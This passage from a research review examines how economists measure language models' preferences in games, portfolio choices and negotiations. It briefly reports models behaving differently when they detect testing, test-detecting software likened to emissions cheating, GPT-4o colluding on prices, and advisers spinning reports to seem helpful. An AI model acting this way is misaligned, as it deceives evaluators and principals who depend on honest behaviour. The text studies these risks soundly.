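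The paper concludes that most of the models disliked inequality more than people do, but some of the even splits may have come from confusion about the rules. If the recipient rejected an offer in this version of the game, the dictator kept the whole pot, so a selfish dictator had no reason to worry about rejection. Yet part of the reason that Phi 4, one of the models, gave for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of that size. That would be a good reason in the ultimatum game. If that reasoning produced the offer, part of the estimated dislike of inequality reflects a mistake about what happens after a rejection.

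Cook and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula can fit almost any behaviour in the dictator game. A good fit in one game is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable objective.

### Six checks of consistency

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested for consistency before estimating any preferences. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. The models had to answer immediately with only the letter A or B.

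A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a numerical score. At the standard setting, the odds of choosing A over B are *e* raised to the difference between their scores. If A scores two points more than B, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the model chooses A 88% of the time. Economists have long used the same equation to describe people's choices, with an option's utility in place of its score. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of seven open models directly. For five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated the odds by asking the same question repeatedly.

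Each check produces a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect consistency.

| Check | What a consistent model does | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Dominance | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
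| Continuity | Changes its preference gradually as a portfolio improves | 1.000 for all |
| Option order | Treats two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Irrelevant third option | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The good transitivity scores matter for trade. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the portfolio it started with. A counterparty could repeat the cycle until the principal's money ran out. Such cycles were rare, although Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest score, failed about one test in seven.

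The models did much worse when the change should have made no difference. A model that picks the first of two identical portfolios 60% of the time scores 0.8 on the option-order check. Six of the twelve models scored below 0.01, so they nearly always chose the portfolio in the same position. On the third-option check, a score of 0.122 for a single comparison would mean that adding a clearly worse portfolio had changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

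These two scores partly measure how decisive a model is. The same bias changes the odds more when a model turns small differences in value into large differences in score. Llama 3.1 8B did best on both checks and was the least decisive of the twelve models, while Gemma 4 did worst on both and was the most decisive. A low score can therefore come from strong preferences as well as a strong bias, so the ranking of the models is less informative than the fact that none of them passed.

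### Why close choices are the problem

A bias towards one position does the principal no harm when two portfolios are identical, and it rarely matters when one is much better. It causes problems mainly when the portfolios differ but the model rates them almost equally.

Qwen 3 14B, for example, gave the first option an average bonus of about 1.4 points. Suppose it prefers portfolio X to portfolio Y by 0.5 points. With the bonus, Y leads by 0.9 points when it is listed first, and X leads by 1.9 when it is. The model is therefore likely to choose whichever comes first, even though its underlying preference for X is the same in both cases. If it preferred X by six points, the bonus would hardly affect the choice.

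Buchanan and Foster showed the seven open models each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model favoured the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs with a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of pairs constructed to be about equally attractive. The underlying preference averaged 6.1 points when one portfolio was better on both measures and 1.8 points when the two were about equally attractive.

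Competing quotes for similar goods are likely to be close too, so a purchasing agent with this bias might favour whichever seller its software lists first. Asking again with the order reversed would reveal the bias. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders before calculating most of their other scores, so the good transitivity results describe the models after a correction that an ordinary agent wouldn't make.

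They also asked four of the smaller open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The position bias became stronger in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B it also switched to the other position. The models became more decisive too, but the bias grew proportionally more than their decisiveness did. None of the twelve models was run as a reasoning model, and the result may be different for models that are.

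A high dominance score for simple portfolios also doesn't guarantee sensible choices in harder tasks. Cook and colleagues gave their models a job-search problem in which a worker receives a daily unemployment benefit until they accept a job at a permanent daily wage. Accepting a wage below the benefit is a mistake however patient the worker is. Nearly all the models sometimes made this mistake. Larger models generally made it less often, but the two reasoning versions of Phi 4 made it more often than the ordinary version.

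### Estimates of risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster then estimated how much each model disliked risk. Their formula subtracts a penalty from a portfolio's expected return. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation. A positive coefficient means the model is risk-averse. All twelve models had positive coefficients, ranging from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

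Suppose the safer of two portfolios has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and the riskier one has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier portfolio's expected return is four percentage points higher, but the sum in its penalty (the squared return plus the squared standard deviation) is larger by 755 (1,044 against 289). A model should therefore prefer the safer portfolio if its coefficient is above 4/755, or about 0.0053. An investor who left the choice to the model would get the safer portfolio from GPT-4o, whose coefficient is 0.007, and the riskier one from GPT-4o mini, whose coefficient is 0.004.

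These estimates also depended on how Buchanan and Foster worded the question. They gave the seven open models two other versions, a compact list and a slightly reworded set of sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's coefficient was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with the reworded sentences and 0.00015 with the list. In the example above, it would choose the safer portfolio with the original or reworded sentences and the riskier one with the list.

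Ministral 3 looked like the most risk-averse model only with the original wording. Its coefficient fell from 0.0114 to about 0.0043 with both alternative wordings, which put it below Gemma 2. Gemma 4's coefficient stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. A risk estimate may therefore be useful for one model and nearly useless for another, which an experiment with a single wording would not reveal. Buchanan and Foster also found that fine-tuning could give a model a chosen level of risk aversion.

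### Roles, witnesses and currency traders

Wording changes that look minor to a person had large effects on some of the models Cook and colleagues tested. In their three versions of the dictator game, the model advised "Player A" on what to offer, was told to take the role of Player A, or was addressed directly as the player. The table shows estimated offers for a very small pot when the model didn't have to explain its answer.

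| Model | As adviser | In the role of Player A | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Llama 4 Scout looks selfish if tested only as an adviser and fair if tested only as a player. OLMo 2 looks fair in both roles. The size of the pot made little difference to any of the models, unlike in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games. A model that behaves consistently across stakes can therefore still behave differently across roles.

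Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader holding $100,000 of currency could offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refused, the trader would receive the full market price. The trader therefore earns the most by offering no discount, just as a dictator earns the most by giving nothing. Models generally offered less as the descriptions became more technical and impersonal, and both Llama 4 models offered no discount in the currency version. Their stated reasoning suggests that the disguise lowered offers partly because the models no longer recognised a well-known experiment.

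Giving the models personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues told the models to answer as 60 fictional people, each described by details such as age, job and education. The personas accounted for about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than about 6% for any of the other six models in that test. Playing an accountant changed Mistral Small 3.1's justification much more than the amount it offered. It offered 45% and presented the offer as a matter of professional values.

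In Mei and colleagues' earlier experiments, changes of wording affected ChatGPT-3 more than ChatGPT-4 in the dictator game. ChatGPT-3 gave away $35.20 on average with the basic instructions, $41.70 when a game host was present and $46.20 when it had to explain its choice. Under the square-root formula, those averages correspond to own-payoff weights of about 0.58, 0.54 and 0.52, compared with about 0.63 for people's average gift. Asking ChatGPT-3 to explain its choice therefore lowered its weight by about as much as the gap between people and ChatGPT-3 with the basic instructions.

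ChatGPT-4 gave $50 under all of these conditions and with every occupation the researchers assigned it. But as the responder in the ultimatum game, it usually accepted as little as $1 when told it was a mathematician and usually demanded $50 when told it was a legislator. It also demanded more on average when the prompt mentioned the proposer's gender, whether male or female.

Earlier rounds and roles also affected the chatbots' choices. Both invested more in the trust game after they had played the banker. ChatGPT-3 opened fewer boxes in the bomb risk game after a bomb had gone off in an earlier round, although the rounds were independent. Past deals may similarly influence an agent that keeps a record of them, and researchers would miss this if they started every test with a fresh session.

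### What a fair comparison with people would need

Framing also affects people's choices, so these results alone don't show that language models, unlike people, lack preferences. Cook and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave less to more socially distant recipients. Buchanan and Foster note that people's attitudes to risk differ between areas of life. Someone who would share $100 with a stranger but refuse a bank a discount isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the two situations have different social meanings even if the payoffs are the same.

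A fair comparison would separate changes of wording that might reasonably affect a choice from those that shouldn't. Telling a model that it is a legislator is an instruction to behave differently, and a person playing the part would probably change their answers too. Swapping the labels on two portfolios gives nobody a reason to choose differently, so the option-order results are better evidence of inconsistency than the occupation results.

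People and models would also have to see the same wordings, and each person would need to answer more than one version. If each half of a group sees a different wording, the experiment shows how the average changes but not how many individuals would change their answers. The studies by Mei, Cook and Buchanan and their colleagues don't include such a test. Mei and colleagues call their analysis of framing far from systematic and suggest comparing how context changes the behaviour of people and AI systems.

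The players would need to understand the task as well. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) estimated a model's preferences only if it first passed a competence test. In the ultimatum game, for example, the model had to calculate what each player would receive. Only two of their nine models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, passed the test for choices between gambles. Most of the models they studied, which are now several generations old, behaved inconsistently across settings. But the human figures came from classic experiments with different instructions, so they don't show whether people would have been more consistent on the same questions.

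Even if people were equally inconsistent, a principal would still have to deal with the model's inconsistency. Human buyers might have different biases that partly cancel out, whereas agents running the same model with the same prompt could all lean towards the first seller on the list.

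## Whether preferences measured in one task predict choices in another

An agent's estimated objective may stay the same when a task is reworded, yet describe its behaviour only in that task. Before letting an agent act in a market, a principal would want to know whether preferences measured in one task predict choices in another. One group of economists has proposed basing AI regulation on such predictions, and several experiments have tested how well they work.

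### The case for transfer

An estimated objective, unlike a record of past choices, implies what a player will do when the payoffs change. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose that, before a company deploys an AI agent, evaluators estimate its objective by fitting a formula to its choices in economic games, then use the formula to predict its behaviour under new payoffs.

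Their example comes from earlier work with Amit Dhanda, in which GPT-4o played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games with varying payoffs. The researchers estimated how strongly it avoided being ahead of the other player (guilt) and being behind (envy). Its guilt parameter was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, while its envy parameter was close to the human level. They also estimated a Kantian weight, which measures how strongly a player favours the action that would be best if everyone chose it. This weight was 0.10 for people and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-4o.

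Such numbers can be used to predict choices. Suppose one player has $10, the other has nothing, and the first can give money away. In the standard formula, the first player's score is their own payoff minus the guilt parameter times their lead. Giving away $1 costs the player $1 but reduces the lead by $2. That reduction is worth $1.34 to GPT-4o, so it should give, but only $0.48 to a player with the human estimate, who should keep the money. If only 40 cents of each dollar reaches the other player, giving away $1 reduces the lead by $1.40. That is worth $0.94 to GPT-4o, less than the $1 it gives up, so it should keep the money too.

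GPT-4o may not follow the second prediction, because Chen and colleagues report that its choices barely responded to changes in payoffs. They call such models "nice but naïve". A model that gave money away in both versions would look guilt-averse in the first, but its choices in the second would not fit the formula. The human benchmark is also uncertain, since Cook and colleagues cited a human estimate of about 0.42 for the same parameter.

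The economists then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few hundred examples of what a formula would recommend. One version learned to maximise its own payoff and another to give weight to Kantian reasoning. The Kantian version did better on some tests unrelated to the games. Its score for resisting prompts designed to bypass safety training rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on part of a social bias test rose from 0.72 to 0.97. It was no less likely to make up facts.

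The models also repeatedly set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. When instructed not to undermine profits, the ordinary GPT-4o gradually raised its price to the monopoly level and sometimes above it. The selfish version settled at the monopoly price, and the Kantian version resisted stable collusion.

These results suggest that training on a few games can change behaviour elsewhere, but they don't show that the original measurements predict it. A guilt parameter of 0.67 gives no reason to charge more than the monopoly price, since doing so lowers the sellers' combined profit. The games also had no customers, so a model that is considerate towards the other player may treat a rival seller the same way, at the customers' expense.

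Chen and colleagues accept that a behavioural profile is useful for governance only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games used to build it. Under their proposal, a certificate would cover one combination of model version, standing instructions, tools, field of use and decision rights, and the developer would have to repeat the tests when any of these changed. An agent that manages other people's money might have to pass versions of the trust game, and one that sets prices might have to pass a repeated pricing game. If a certified system caused harm, a court would presume that the developer was not negligent unless someone showed otherwise. A stricter regime would also require insurance.

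*AI Behavioral Science* warns against generalizing beyond the contexts sampled, and limiting the certificate in this way is consistent with that warning. But the limit also weakens the case for using games, which save effort only if their results carry over to at least some untested situations. If every new set of tools or instructions requires a new test, the evaluator might do better to test the agent on the job itself.

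### An experiment with three dilemmas

Abels and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring the same preferences in short elicitation tasks and in longer games. They assumed that a player scores each outcome as follows:

*m* × [(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff] − *q* × payoff gap + *e* × environmental outcome

Here *m* is the weight on money, *a* is the partner's share of that weight, *q* is the dislike of inequality and *e* is the weight on the environment. A player who likes inequality has a negative *q*. The absolute values of *m*, *q* and *e* add up to 1. The part in square brackets is the linear formula that Mei and colleagues used, with *b* equal to 1 − *a*. A player who cares equally about both players' money has *a* = 0.5, and one who is completely selfish about money has *a* = 0.

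Players with the same objective can still choose differently if one is short-sighted or careless. The researchers therefore estimated five further parameters:

- how much the player discounts later rounds
- how often it looks only at the current round
- how reliably it picks the action with the higher score
- how strongly it tends to repeat or avoid its last action
- how often it picks at random

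Abels and colleagues estimated all the parameters together, favouring combinations that made the model's actual choices likely. Comparing choices across games with different lengths and payoffs helps to separate these tendencies from preferences, although the researchers acknowledge that it can't do so completely.

In each game, the model and a scripted partner received 10 tokens per round for up to five rounds, and each chose a number from 0 to 10. The prompt stated the partner's rule. In the public goods game, contributions raised the players' combined earnings in most scenarios. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players risked losing some or all of the tokens they had kept if their joint contribution fell below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they decided how heavily to exploit a shared stock that could collapse. Choices also affected an environmental score, which the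 researchers reported separately from earnings.

The elicitation tasks consisted of 15 instruments, ten established and five new, with 220 menus of options in total. In some menus, the model chose how to divide tokens with a passive recipient. In others, it chose between keeping tokens and spending them on an environmental cause, such as retiring European emission permits.

Abels and colleagues tested three models with public weights: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played 500 scenarios of every game. The researchers first tested the models without telling them what to value, and then with 24 personas that set out different priorities.

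### What the elicitation tasks missed

Without a persona, all three models looked generous in the elicitation tasks. Their estimated *a* was about 0.5, meaning they weighted the recipient's payoff about as much as their own. In every game, *a* was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also high in the elicitation tasks and much lower in the games, while dislike of inequality was close to zero in both.

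These estimates can imply opposite choices. For example, in a public goods scenario where each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, a model that contributes all 10 tokens loses 4 and earns its partner 8. If we ignore the environment, the model should contribute everything if *a* = 0.5, because it then weights its partner's tokens as highly as its own, and nothing if *a* = 0.

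In other scenarios, both objectives lead to the same action. Suppose the threshold in the collective-risk dilemma is 10 tokens, the partner will contribute 5, and falling short means a 90% chance of losing everything. A selfish player who starts with 10 tokens keeps 5 by contributing 5, but only 1 on average by contributing nothing. The selfish player therefore contributes 5, which saves the partner's tokens too. An evaluator who saw only this scenario could easily mistake self-interest for concern for the partner.

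Abels and colleagues therefore also compared the outcomes of the models' choices with the outcomes predicted from the elicitation tasks. They looked only at the final round, where poor planning can't explain a difference. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more and their partners received much less than predicted.

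Someone who had read only the elicitation results would have expected the agents to give money away. A principal would have been pleasantly surprised that its agent kept more than expected, while a counterparty who had trusted those results would have been disappointed.

It is less clear why the models changed. Abels and colleagues suggest that isolated, one-off decisions may reveal different preferences from those that guide a model when several goals compete. The partner may also have mattered, since it was a passive recipient in the elicitation tasks but followed a rule stated to the model in the games. Araujo and Uhlig found that several models treated people and AIs differently in the ultimatum game, so a model may have given less consideration to a partner that resembled a program. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

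### Personas across settings

The 24 personas provided another test because the researchers knew what each one was supposed to value. Some cared about only one thing, such as their own payoff or the environment, while others balanced two or three goals. One cared about nothing, so the researchers left it out of comparisons that needed a target.

The models broadly followed these descriptions. Intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and at 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. In the games, the average *a* was 0.052 for personas meant to ignore the partner's payoff and 0.929 for those meant to care about the partner's payoff but not their own.

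However, predictions can be far off in one setting even when the overall correlation is strong. The persona that cared only about the environment should have had an *e* of 1. Its average was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.945 in the elicitation tasks, but 0.423 in the common-pool resource dilemma. Someone who used the elicitation tasks to predict how this persona would manage a shared resource would have greatly overestimated its concern for the environment.

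The games were also poor at distinguishing moderate priorities. Personas meant to give money a weight of one third had an average estimated weight of 0.471, and those meant to give it one half averaged 0.484. A user who asks an agent to care "somewhat more" about profit may see no difference in what it does.

### Prediction from one game to another

Abels and colleagues then fitted their model of behaviour to one game and used it, without adjustment, to predict choices in the other two. They compared its predictions with those of a nearly perfect planner that had exactly the preferences described in the persona. The transferred model was generally at least as accurate as the planner. It was more accurate in every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma and modestly less accurate in a few of the others. When the researchers scored the whole range of predicted choices, not only the most likely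 one, the transferred model did better than the planner in every transfer.

For all three models and on every measure, data from the collective-risk dilemma predicted play in the public goods game and the common-pool resource dilemma better than data from either of those games predicted play in the other. The researchers suggest that this is because the collective-risk dilemma shares a feature with each. Contributing costs money immediately, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as restraint can in the common-pool resource dilemma. By contrast, predictions of the public goods game based on the common-pool resource dilemma estimated the resulting payoffs less accurately than the planner did, for all three models.

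The comparison somewhat favours the transferred model, because a planner that almost never makes mistakes is easy to beat. The planner gives nearly zero probability to any action except the best one, so it is penalised heavily whenever the player does something else. The transferred model had learned from the first game how erratic the player was. Some of its success may therefore come from correctly predicting mistakes and habits. That may not matter to a principal who only wants to know what an agent will do.

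Preferences estimated in one game also correlated with those estimated in another about as strongly as the persona descriptions did, and sometimes more strongly. Estimates from the elicitation tasks generally correlated less well, especially for the weights on money and the environment. But for Gemma and Qwen, they tracked altruism well across personas, so they could be used to identify which personas were more generous, even though they overestimated how generous the models were without a persona.

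All three games used tokens, 11 possible actions and the same kind of partner, and described the choice as a contribution or effort in a community. They resembled one another much more than any of them resembles negotiating the price of a used car. Each game had only one description, so the experiment doesn't show whether the transfer would hold if the wording changed. The partners' rules were also known in advance, whereas a counterparty in a real negotiation doesn't announce how it will respond to each offer.

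### Principles, rewards and beliefs

A simpler way to measure a preference is to ask the model what it prefers. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to endorse or reject 23 general principles, each worded ten ways, and then to make choices in specific situations. If a model endorsed a principle nine times out of ten but followed it in only half the situations, its deviation was 0.4.

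The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini. It varied a good deal by subject:

| Subject | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.466 | 0.260 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.203 | 0.248 |
| Reciprocity | 0.617 | 0.288 |

In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed less demanded an equal bonus, it attributed the demand to greed, but when it had contributed less itself, it explained the same demand by saying that performance is hard to measure. An agent that changes its idea of fairness to suit its own position might well do so in a negotiation, where both sides can usually appeal to a principle.

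Some of the other deviations are less convincing. One question asked whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. The situations then had the model play a particular man or woman choosing one. That character's choice doesn't contradict the first answer, which is a belief about people in general. Similarly, someone who would sacrifice one life to save five can consistently refuse to sacrifice two. Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. An evaluator who relies on stated principles may learn nothing about such a model.

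A model's ranking of outcomes may have little influence on its work, even when that ranking is very consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The rankings they fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

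The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. For half of the texts, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and for the other half it came from the bottom third. Other language models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. The judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

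The models could have written better. When the prompt urged them to do their best, the judges preferred the resulting texts 76.8% of the time, though some of this may be due to length, since those texts were longer and the judges tended to favour longer ones. What the sponsor promised also affected the writing, which was worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful. But preferring an outcome in a list of choices didn't lead the models to work harder for it. A company that gives an agent a goal it has shown a preference for shouldn't expect better performance for that reason alone.

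Predicting a model's choices also depends on knowing what it believes, because even a selfish seller will accept a low price if it thinks no better offer is coming. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they report. They asked a model how likely a patient was to have a certain condition and, in a separate session, asked it to choose an action for the same patient.

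Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' stated probabilities match their decisions in diagnostic tasks across four medical settings. If a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of being ill, but those it chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often than those it sends home, its decisions must reflect information missing from the stated probability. This test requires no assumptions about the model's preferences. It found discrepancies, but they were small for the strongest models. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a reasonable guide to its decisions, at least in tasks with a clear right answer, but researchers can't check a preference for fairness against the facts in the same way.

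### Reasons for failed transfer

One possible reason is that a model recalls the expected answer to a famous game, as Cook and colleagues' currency-trading version of the dictator game suggested. GPT-4o's indifference to payoffs also fits this explanation, because a memorised answer wouldn't change with them. But a model that couldn't work out the consequences would show the same indifference.

Chen and colleagues suggest drawing each test from a very large set of payoffs, descriptions and settings, so that a developer can't prepare a model for a few well-known games. If a developer added software that recognised the tests and made the agent play fairly only during them, Chen and colleagues would treat it as regulators treat devices that cheat on car emissions tests.

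New games wouldn't solve the problem if the model could still detect that it was being tested. *AI Behavioral Science* compares this to demand effects, in which people in an experiment do what they think the researcher wants. The results of Abels and colleagues are compatible with such an effect, since a menu of ways to share tokens looks more like a test of character than a multi-round game does. But this is weak evidence because the games were also obviously artificial. A better experiment would put the same payoffs into a task that the model treated as real work.

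Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single narrow task, writing insecure code, and found that it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *AI Behavioral Science* cites this experiment as evidence that one model may have several behavioural profiles, while Chen and colleagues cite it as a sign that training can have broad effects. It supports both points. If a small amount of training can change behaviour across many tasks, an evaluator may be able to instil a preference that carries over to other tasks, but an unrelated round of training may also undo it.

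Abels and colleagues ran fixed copies of the models on their own computers, so unannounced updates can't explain the gap between the elicitation tasks and the games. For commercial models, the best evidence about such updates is indirect. Affonso's comparison of Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash shows how much cooperation can differ between versions, but Google released those under different names. To detect unannounced changes, *AI Behavioral Science* recommends repeating a fixed set of tests over time and recording the exact model, date and prompt for each.

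A prediction can fail even if the preference stays the same, because changing one detail of a task may change what the model assumes about the other details. *AI Behavioral Science* describes work by Gui and Toubia, who found that a language model told that a product was expensive also assumed that competing products were expensive. A researcher who raised the price to measure the model's price sensitivity would then underestimate it. The same could happen to an evaluator who tested a purchasing agent with one seller's price and didn't specify the prices of other sellers.

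### The comparison with people

People's preferences in one task don't perfectly predict their choices in another either. Gu and colleagues note that economists have long found differences between what people say they prefer and what they choose.

Abels and colleagues point out that established measures of people's social and risk preferences give reliable scores and predict choices with real money at stake. Researchers have often applied the same measures to language models without checking whether this holds for them too. Abels and colleagues gave their 15 instruments and three games only to models, so their results don't show that models are less consistent than people on the same tasks.

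Asking people what they believe can influence what they do next, as Yamin and colleagues note. Researchers studying transfer in models can avoid this problem by asking each question in a fresh session, but deployed agents don't always start fresh. Gu and colleagues observed that models often tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers when the general question and the specific situations appeared in the same conversation. An agent that has just stated a principle may therefore follow it more closely than experiments with fresh sessions suggest.

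## What changes when the model acts on someone's behalf

When researchers give a model an economic game, they usually don't tell it what goal to pursue, so its choices show its default preferences. A deployed agent also has instructions from its principal, but no instructions cover every choice. Someone who sells a bicycle through an agent may set a minimum price without saying how quickly to lower the asking price, whether to include the lock, or what to do if the buyer claims to be short of money. Buchanan and Foster argue that defaults matter because a principal who leaves a trade-off open also gives the model the authority to settle it.

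### What the agent learns from its principal

The AI adviser in the model that Immorlica and colleagues propose learns what its user wants only through their conversation. One of their examples is a search. The user knows what they want but not which options exist, while the AI knows the options but has only the user's description to go on. It returns the option *x* with the highest value of

*u′*(*x*) − *γ*(*x*)

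Here *u′* is the preference the user describes, and *γ* is a penalty the developer has built in to steer the AI away from certain results. A user whose real preference is *u* could cancel the penalty by describing *u* + *γ*, if they knew the penalty exactly. Users rarely know the penalty or the options that well, and Immorlica and colleagues show that a user who misstates their preferences to steer the AI can lose value.

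Their other main example is an adviser whose developer rewards it for seeming helpful at the time. Such an adviser may dwell on a product's surprising features, and a rational user may gain nothing from the advice even if every statement is accurate. An agent that reports back on a negotiation could similarly make a mediocre deal sound good.

### A sale with $40 to divide

A simple sale shows how much a default could cost a principal. Suppose an item costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The two gains always add up to $40, which economists call the surplus.

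Suppose also that the seller's agent treats its client's gain as the "own payoff" in Mei and colleagues' formulas. Under the linear formula, its score is

*b*(*p* − 60) + (1 − *b*)(100 − *p*)

When *b* is 0.5, the score is 20 at every price, so the agent is indifferent between winning the whole surplus for its client and giving it all to the buyer. Under the square-root formula, the agent aims to keep a share *b*²/(*b*² + (1 − *b*)²) of the surplus for its client, so it aims for a price of $60 plus that share of $40.

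| Own-payoff weight (*b*) | Best price, linear formula | Best price, square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $60 | $72.31 |
| 0.5 | Any price from $60 to $100 | $80.00 |
| 0.6 | $100 | $87.69 |
| 1.0 | $100 | $100.00 |

With the square-root formula, an agent with a weight of 0.5 aims for $80 and one with a weight of 0.6 aims for about $88. The agent with the 0.5 weight is more generous, so it earns its client about $8 less on each sale, and the buyer keeps the difference.

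The more generous price can still be better for the client. If the buyer would certainly accept $80 but might walk away from $88, the seller should ask for $88 only if the buyer is more than 72% likely to accept it. The agent also needs to know what the item is worth to the buyer, which a seller usually has to guess.

The weight to put into the formula also differs between games. ChatGPT-4's estimated weight as the banker in the trust game implies a price of about $72, while its weight as the proposer in the ultimatum game implies $100.

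Some instructions could change the price. If the seller sets a reservation price (the lowest price they would accept) of $70, an agent that already aims for $80 has no reason to change its target. An instruction to get the highest possible price might move the target to $100, if it fully replaced the default. Under the linear formula with a weight of 0.5, even a slight hint would be enough to move the target, because the agent has no competing preference.

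A seller who suspects that the agent is too generous might also lie to it. Suppose the agent splits the surplus evenly and the seller claims that the item cost $76. If the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the agent will aim for $88, halfway between the two. But if it is worth only $70 to the buyer, no acceptable price covers the supposed cost, so the agent walks away from a sale that would have produced a surplus of $10. Immorlica and colleagues describe this kind of loss.

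### People who write instructions for the same goal

How much the instructions matter depends partly on who writes them. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them created a surplus of $4,000. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

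Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent, and these agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. The playbooks had to work for different values of the car and the outside options. Before submitting their playbooks, participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many trial negotiations as they wanted.

The bonus was the average of a participant's surplus in the two roles, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents always agreed on $20,000 would earn $2. The bonus gave everyone the same goal, so differences in preferences, such as risk tolerance, should not have affected the results.

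The results still varied at least as much as when people bargained with one another directly. Some variation was inevitable because a language model can respond differently to identical instructions. But when the researchers matched each agent with different counterparties, they found that outcomes differed systematically depending on who had written the instructions. The writers' individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes. Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text), presumably of the instructions, explained 63%.

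The principals' characteristics, including gender and personality, helped to predict the outcomes, even though the agents received only what the principals wrote. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those found when people bargain directly with each other, so a good bargainer won't necessarily write good instructions. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency", and warns that it could become a new source of inequality.

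According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, bad instructions set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones were much richer. The bicycle seller's minimum price would be a bad instruction by this standard. It rules out some deals, but the agent still follows its defaults in choosing among the rest.

Imas and colleagues report that more capable models made little difference to the results. In their experiment, knowing which model an agent used would therefore have been a poor substitute for knowing its instructions. But they didn't measure default preferences in games, so we can't tell how much of the remaining variation those preferences would explain. Participants also had an unusually clear goal and could practise for free, unlike many principals.

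### Principals who stay in the conversation

A principal can fill gaps in the instructions by staying available for questions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, using 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In one condition, each agent received a full description of its user's preferences and negotiated alone. In the other, one of the two agents had to learn those preferences from a user played by GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent could consult this user at any point and needed the user's approval for the final deal.

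Agents acting for a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one, even though both had the same preferences. The gain was 35.8% in a negotiation over the price of a single item, but earnings did not change significantly in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7% on average, which was not statistically significant.

The gain came from what the user said. It disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and fell to 7.0% when the user gave real answers before the negotiation but not during it. An agent that knows all its client's preferences may therefore still bargain less hard than one whose client speaks up during the negotiation. The simulated users may have been more demanding or articulate than real ones, so the size of the effect could differ with people.

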